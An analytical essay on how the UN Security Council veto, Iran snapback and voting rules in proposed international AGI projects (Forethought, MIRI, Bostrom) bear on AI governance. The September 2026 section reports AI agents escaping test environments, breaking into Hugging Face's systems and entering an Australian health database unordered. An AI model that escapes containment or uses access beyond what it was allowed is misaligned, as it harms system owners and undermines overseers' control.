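The United States tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, but it had left the nuclear deal two years earlier. Nearly all the other Council members replied that it no longer had the right, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the option expired. On 19 September, only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and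 the sanctions returned on 28 September (GMT).

Iran, Russia and China reject the result. They say the three European governments had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. Russia and China treat the restored sanctions as void, and their vetoes in September 2026 kept a panel of experts from monitoring them. Snapback formally overcame the veto but could not make two great powers apply sanctions they considered illegal.

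Cooperation ended in both cases because the permanent members' interests changed. Russia and China did not want new nuclear states, and while their relations with Washington were tolerable, they were willing to give something up to prevent them. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia needed weapons from North Korea and Iran, and China had less reason to help the United States. An AI agreement could break down for the same reason. Its drafters would do well to make monitoring permanent from the start, so that a vote would be needed to end it rather than to continue it. They could also include a snapback clause, but the United States and China would probably not accept one that applied to them.

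### The Council's debates on AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. Reuters reported in *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) that the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, called for global governance of the technology. China said AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned governments against using it for censorship or repression.

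The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025), where China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to a few countries deciding how the world governs AI (Zhang, *China's envoy*, 2024).

The American position had changed by the third meeting, which South Korea held on 24 September 2025. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) that Ma urged countries to reach a consensus on global governance. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, reported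 that Russia repeated its complaint that the Council was duplicating work done elsewhere. France wanted the Council to discuss AI but to coordinate with other forums, and both France and Britain pointed to uses in peacekeeping, such as early warning.

That December, Slovenia drew up a joint statement on AI and security, which the Stimson Center describes in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Denmark, Greece and France signed it, but the other four permanent members did not.

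The Council returned to AI several times in September 2026. On 2 September it held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts, according to *Aware but Unwired*, by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Three weeks later France, which held the presidency, called the first Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, according to a count cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models reached outside systems during tests.

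The briefers on 23 September were OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their proposals. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and fast incident reporting. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments. Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and for international agreements on making AI safe by design. Delangue suggested making companies disclose full records of what their agents do.

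Governments could meet most of these requests without the Council's coercive powers. A reporting system or a testing standard can begin with the states that want it. Verification is different because someone must decide what happens when a state fails or refuses it.

The permanent members disagreed even about the first steps:

- **United States.** Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with "new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.
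- **China.** Fu called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also attacked exclusive technology blocs and defended each country's right to choose its own AI products, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).
- **Britain.** Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards.
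- **France.** Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism.
- **Russia.** Its deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level and that any international dialogue should proceed by consensus, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

China has so far had to give up little by supporting UN oversight. As long as the United States refuses it, China does not have to decide whether to admit inspectors to its own data centres.

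Press accounts of the September meeting mention no resolution or agreed statement. Barrot called the meeting the first step in a regulatory effort that would take time, according to Puel's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The Council held another debate on 24 November, about resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and for independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). To build cooperation, he looked mainly outside the Council, to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice. By early December there was no public sign of a Council resolution on AI.

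No AI resolution came to a vote in the Security Council, so no permanent member had to veto one. The veto may have discouraged governments from drafting a resolution, but removing it would not have created agreement. A General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, was almost as divided on 25 November. It approved a draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

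### When AI counts as a threat to the peace

The Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39 of the Charter before it can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council can apply the term widely. Past examples include terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, in 2014, the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Nothing in the text excludes AI, but any permanent member can veto the finding.

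France argued in September that AI spreads expertise which people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that this reasoning would bring AI within the Council's remit. The reasoning fits best where someone uses AI to build a weapon the Council already treats as a threat. Loss of control is less familiar to the Council. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had got into a government database of health statistics. Apparently no government had ordered it to. The Council would have to decide whether that threatened peace and whether the United States was responsible for failing to prevent it, and the United States could veto either decision.

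The Center on International Cooperation identifies five gaps in the Council's preparation for AI, including uncertainty about how Article 39 applies. It also finds that the Council lacks regular technical advice and struggles to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm. It argues that a dedicated AI body or a new agenda item would require a consensus that the permanent members do not have, and recommends regular briefings and better use of existing expert panels instead.

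That conclusion may be too strong legally. The veto does not apply to adding agenda items, and in 1959 the Council set up a subcommittee on the fighting in Laos, despite a Soviet vote against it, by treating the decision as procedural. A majority might try to create a small fact-finding group on AI the same way. But the group could not compel a company in California or Hangzhou to open its records, and without American or Chinese help it would learn little about the systems that matter most.

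### What the Council could still do

Removing the veto would not by itself make enforcement against a great power safe. In June 1950 the Council was able to recommend military help for South Korea because the Soviet Union was boycotting it. The American-led force under the UN flag later advanced towards the Chinese border, and China entered the war. A Council majority that ordered the closure of Chinese or American data centres today would be confronting a nuclear power. The order would probably fail without force, but using force could start a war out of all proportion to the violation.

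The risk of war is a good reason for a veto over force, and perhaps over sanctions, but a poor one for a veto over investigations. An inspectors' report on an American or Chinese laboratory would embarrass a government, but it would not oblige anyone to attack. Separating the decision to investigate from the decision to enforce would let other states respond on their own with better information.

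The Council would be more useful against third parties. If the United States and China agreed on limits and persuaded the other three permanent members, the Council could oblige every UN member to observe them, including countries that had refused to sign a treaty. It could sanction a state that hosted developers who moved there to avoid the limits. Washington and Beijing have made only a small start. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow agreement on AI incidents that they reached outside the Council in September 2026. If they later took a broader agreement to the Council, the history of the North Korea sanctions suggests that they should settle the inspectors' mandate and the penalties in the first resolution, while they still agreed.

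## The case against fixing the founders' powers, and the voting rules proposed instead

States can agree on inspections and penalties most easily at the start, but settling terms early also preserves the powers the founders gave themselves. Critics of a permanent veto argue that an AI institution should not give lasting blocking power to whichever states lead in AI when it is founded. Those states could fall behind and keep their veto, as Britain and France arguably have in the Security Council. A state could also use its place in the institution to make its lead permanent. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI advanced fast enough. Its founders' voting shares could then matter more than any Council seat does.

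### Why the Security Council has changed so little

The Council is the standard example of lock-in because each permanent member can block any change to its own powers. Article 108 of the UN Charter (*Chapter XVIII*) requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, to ratify it. With 193 members, each threshold is 129 states.

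Article 109 provides for a conference to review the whole Charter, but none has ever met. If none had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal to call one had to go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could then have called the conference, and no permanent member could have vetoed the call. But each permanent member could still have refused to ratify the conference's recommendations.

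UN members have amended the Charter only five times, and have never changed the veto. Van der Merwe and Hadshar attribute the amendments to the growth in membership after decolonisation. In December 1963, the Assembly adopted amendments that added four elected seats to the Council, enlarging it from eleven members to fifteen, and raised the required majority from seven votes to nine. The permanent members now needed four elected members to pass a resolution instead of two, and the elected members could carry a procedural vote by themselves for the first time. The other amendments enlarged the UN's Economic and Social Council twice and adjusted the voting rule in Article 109, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*.

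Two permanent seats changed hands without a Charter amendment. In 1971 the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as the holder of China's seat, 22 years after the Communists took power on the mainland. Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991. The Council could therefore adapt when a different government claimed an existing seat, but it has never added or removed a permanent one.

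Plans to add permanent seats have failed partly because the reformers disagree. CIVICUS's *UN Security Council*, by a global alliance of civil society groups, sets out the main proposals:

- **The African Union** wants two permanent African seats with full vetoes and five more elected ones, on a Council of 26.
- **Brazil, Germany, India and Japan**, known as the G4, propose six new permanent seats, whose holders would get a veto only after a review period of 10 to 15 years.
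- **Uniting for Consensus** rejects any new permanent seats and prefers longer elected terms. Italy leads the group, and Argentina, Mexico, Pakistan and South Korea belong to it. Most of these countries are neighbours or rivals of a G4 candidate.

The permanent members are divided too. France and Britain support six new permanent seats. The United States would accept two for Africa, without vetoes. China also backs African seats but strongly opposes a seat for Japan, and Russia warns against making the Council too broad.

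In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments promised to work towards a single reform model and to intensify talks on the veto, including limits on its scope and use. Governments negotiating in the General Assembly since 2009 have even considered abolishing it. In March 2026, Security Council Report still expected the veto to remain unchanged for the foreseeable future.

Article 108 therefore only partly explains the failure to add seats, since rival groups of states might have blocked each other's plans even without it. It better explains why the veto has survived, because any Charter amendment limiting the veto would need the consent of the five states that hold it.

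### How the United States gave up votes in Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers a precedent in which the leading state did give up power. Intelsat was an international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was far enough ahead to build one alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a system that would reach developing countries. In August 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

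Members put up capital and received votes according to their use of the system, which they first estimated from international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls also counted, and those to places such as Hawaii and Guam raised the American share. The United States began with about 60% of the votes. Its share would shrink as new members joined, but the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it.

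Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after sixty days. So Europe could delay these decisions but could not stop them if the other three allies sided with Washington. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

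The interim agreements also obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent terms. The talks opened in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run it. They also made it easier for members to set up regional satellite networks, which the United States had wanted to prevent.

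The United States had expected these talks to weaken its position. It agreed to them in 1964 in exchange for a quick agreement that favoured it at first, when members would choose the type of satellite. Everyone involved also expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms for a few years and bargain from a stronger position later. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade over AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

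### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought adapts this model for a project that would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the supply of AI chips. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

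The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules, whether or not they joined. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies and individuals would have no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, which the United States could supply alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the AI's basic aims, deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision because everyone else together would have at most 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block one, however few votes they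 held.

The two-thirds vote is a weaker check than it looks, because equity without votes isn't counted in the total. Forethought puts the American share of votes at 52%, which is right only if every share carries a vote.

| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Other eight founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 15.0% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 19.5% |
| The founders' equity only | 77.6% | 22.4% |

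In the first case, the founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough for a major decision. All the other countries together would have 33%, just too few to block one. But if one founder dissented, the other founders would probably need some votes from non-founders.

The United States would pass the two-thirds mark alone once 22% of the equity carried no votes. It would start in that position if unsold shares did not count, and would stay there if companies and individuals bought nearly all the shares for sale. The only real limit on American power would then be the requirement that six founders agree. Forethought's main proposal includes that requirement, but its draft treaty leaves it out. As drafted, the treaty might let the United States alone set the AI's aims, release its weights and even amend the treaty. The omission looks like an oversight, and the other founders would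 need to correct it before signing.

### Two decisions under three voting rules

Suppose the United States wants to deploy a powerful new model and other governments object. Later, a training run in an American data centre alarms them, but the United States wants it to continue. The table compares what would happen under Forethought's rule, MIRI's rule, and in an AI body that copied the Security Council's membership and voting rule.

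| Rule | Deploy a model the US wants | Halt a run the US wants to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Any other permanent member can block it | The US can veto the halt |
| MIRI draft | China can block the training run needed to make the model | The US can veto a pause in an approved run |
| Forethought | Any four other founders can block it | The US can defeat the motion with its own votes |

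Under the Council's rule, the United States would need nine votes and no veto to deploy the model, so seven members could also stop it by withholding their votes. The rule gives a veto to China and Russia but not to Japan or Germany. Forethought's rule instead gives influence to American allies, who would need to act in a group of at least four.

Scher and colleagues focus on training in their MIRI draft, so China could intervene earlier. It could veto any exception to the upper limit on training, or have its inspectors reject a smaller run. Once a run had started, the technical body could order a pause if monitoring found worrying abilities or behaviour. But the draft lets either power veto the body's decisions and makes no exception for pauses, so Washington could cancel the order. The government that discovers a run above the limit, however, must halt it without waiting for a vote.

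Halting a run is not on Forethought's list of major decisions, so a simple majority would decide and the United States could defeat the proposal. The other founders might argue that a halt counts as enforcement, which is on the list, but the proposal would then need two-thirds of the votes and the United States could still block it.

None of the three voting rules therefore lets other states stop an approved American run against Washington's wishes. A better rule would divide a large run into stages and require a new vote before each one. If Forethought's project treated each approval as a major decision, four founders could stop the run by withholding approval for the next stage. They could also use that power to extract unrelated concessions, so the project would need to use few stages.

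In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes relying on company shares instead of a treaty. One or more AGI companies would sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country. Some shares could carry far more votes than others, and a company might reserve these high-vote shares for citizens of countries that accept common AI rules. The host government, probably that of the United States, would promise not to nationalise the company but could still stop it from developing or deploying a model. Bostrom argues that this would be quicker to set up than an intergovernmental project because it builds on existing companies and property law. However, foreign shareholders could not overrule the host government if it blocked a project, and they would need enough votes in the company to stop a project that the government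 supported. Wealthier people could also buy more influence, and the richest 1% of people own almost half of all wealth.

### Whether the safeguards would hold

Forethought's treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Until then the United States could block any amendment, as a permanent member can under Article 108. Protection against lock-in therefore depends mostly on the deadline, and the draft does not specify what happens if members miss it. If the old terms continued, the United States would have little reason to accept less favourable ones. If they lapsed, it would still have half the project's data centres on its territory and probably the leading AI companies.

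The Intelsat talks succeeded when the American lead was shrinking and the United States still needed other countries' cooperation. America's allies have more to bargain with in AI. The Netherlands makes machines that chip factories cannot currently replace, and the allies could threaten to withhold such equipment or sell it to China. But Forethought notes that this dependence could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. A deadline up to five years after AGI would therefore delay the hardest bargaining until the allies had the least to offer. The allies would do better to settle the later terms before the project began, including an automatic cut in the American share if talks failed, similar to the default that snapback used to get around the veto.

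Even an automatic cut in the founders' powers would be only a legal rule, and Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member that had gained a decisive advantage. An expiry date could still help, because it would deny that member a legal claim to permanent power and give its domestic opponents a rule to cite.

The plan's technical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over once the project has built AGI, even if legal promises fail. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

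Forethought does not make clear whether each founder could use the kill switches alone. If so, New Zealand could shut down the project. Bostrom describes a more flexible version in which countries regularly send coded messages to the data centres, which stop working if too few messages arrive. Bostrom intends this to protect foreign investors, but Forethought's founders could adapt it to halt a run. If the centres needed messages from six of the nine founders, any four could withhold theirs and stop a run that they could not stop by voting.

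It is uncertain how well such controls would work against the country that hosts the machines. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible". The project would have to decrypt the weights in some form to run the model, and a government that seized a data centre then might copy them. It could also try to disable the switches, or train a replacement model with the same engineers. Keeping half the computing power abroad would make a takeover less rewarding, but the remaining half might be enough. The safeguards would probably give the other founders some time to respond, which is useful only if they can still put pressure on Washington.

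The plan gives China little reason to trust the project. Forethought leaves China out as a founder because it assumes the United States would not accept it as one. China could join later, and the plan leaves Taiwan out as a founder partly to make that easier. As an ordinary member, China could buy shares and receive profits, but it would have no founder's vote and no part of the encrypted weights. Even if it bought all the equity for sale, it would not have enough votes to block a major decision. In return, it would need the project's permission to train its largest models.

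The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 launched a rival network, Intersputnik, which remained small and did the United States little harm. A Chinese AGI project would be a far more serious rival, and fear of losing to it could push the founders to take risks. The plan's trade penalties might not deter China, and Bostrom concedes that the right to buy shares in American AGI companies would not currently persuade rivals to give up their own projects.

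Making China a tenth founder would not solve the problem. Seven founders would then have to agree to a major decision, so China would need three others to block one. But the other nine would be the United States and its allies. To provide real protection, they would have to offer China its own veto. They could limit that veto to a fixed term, but China might refuse to give it up when the term ended.
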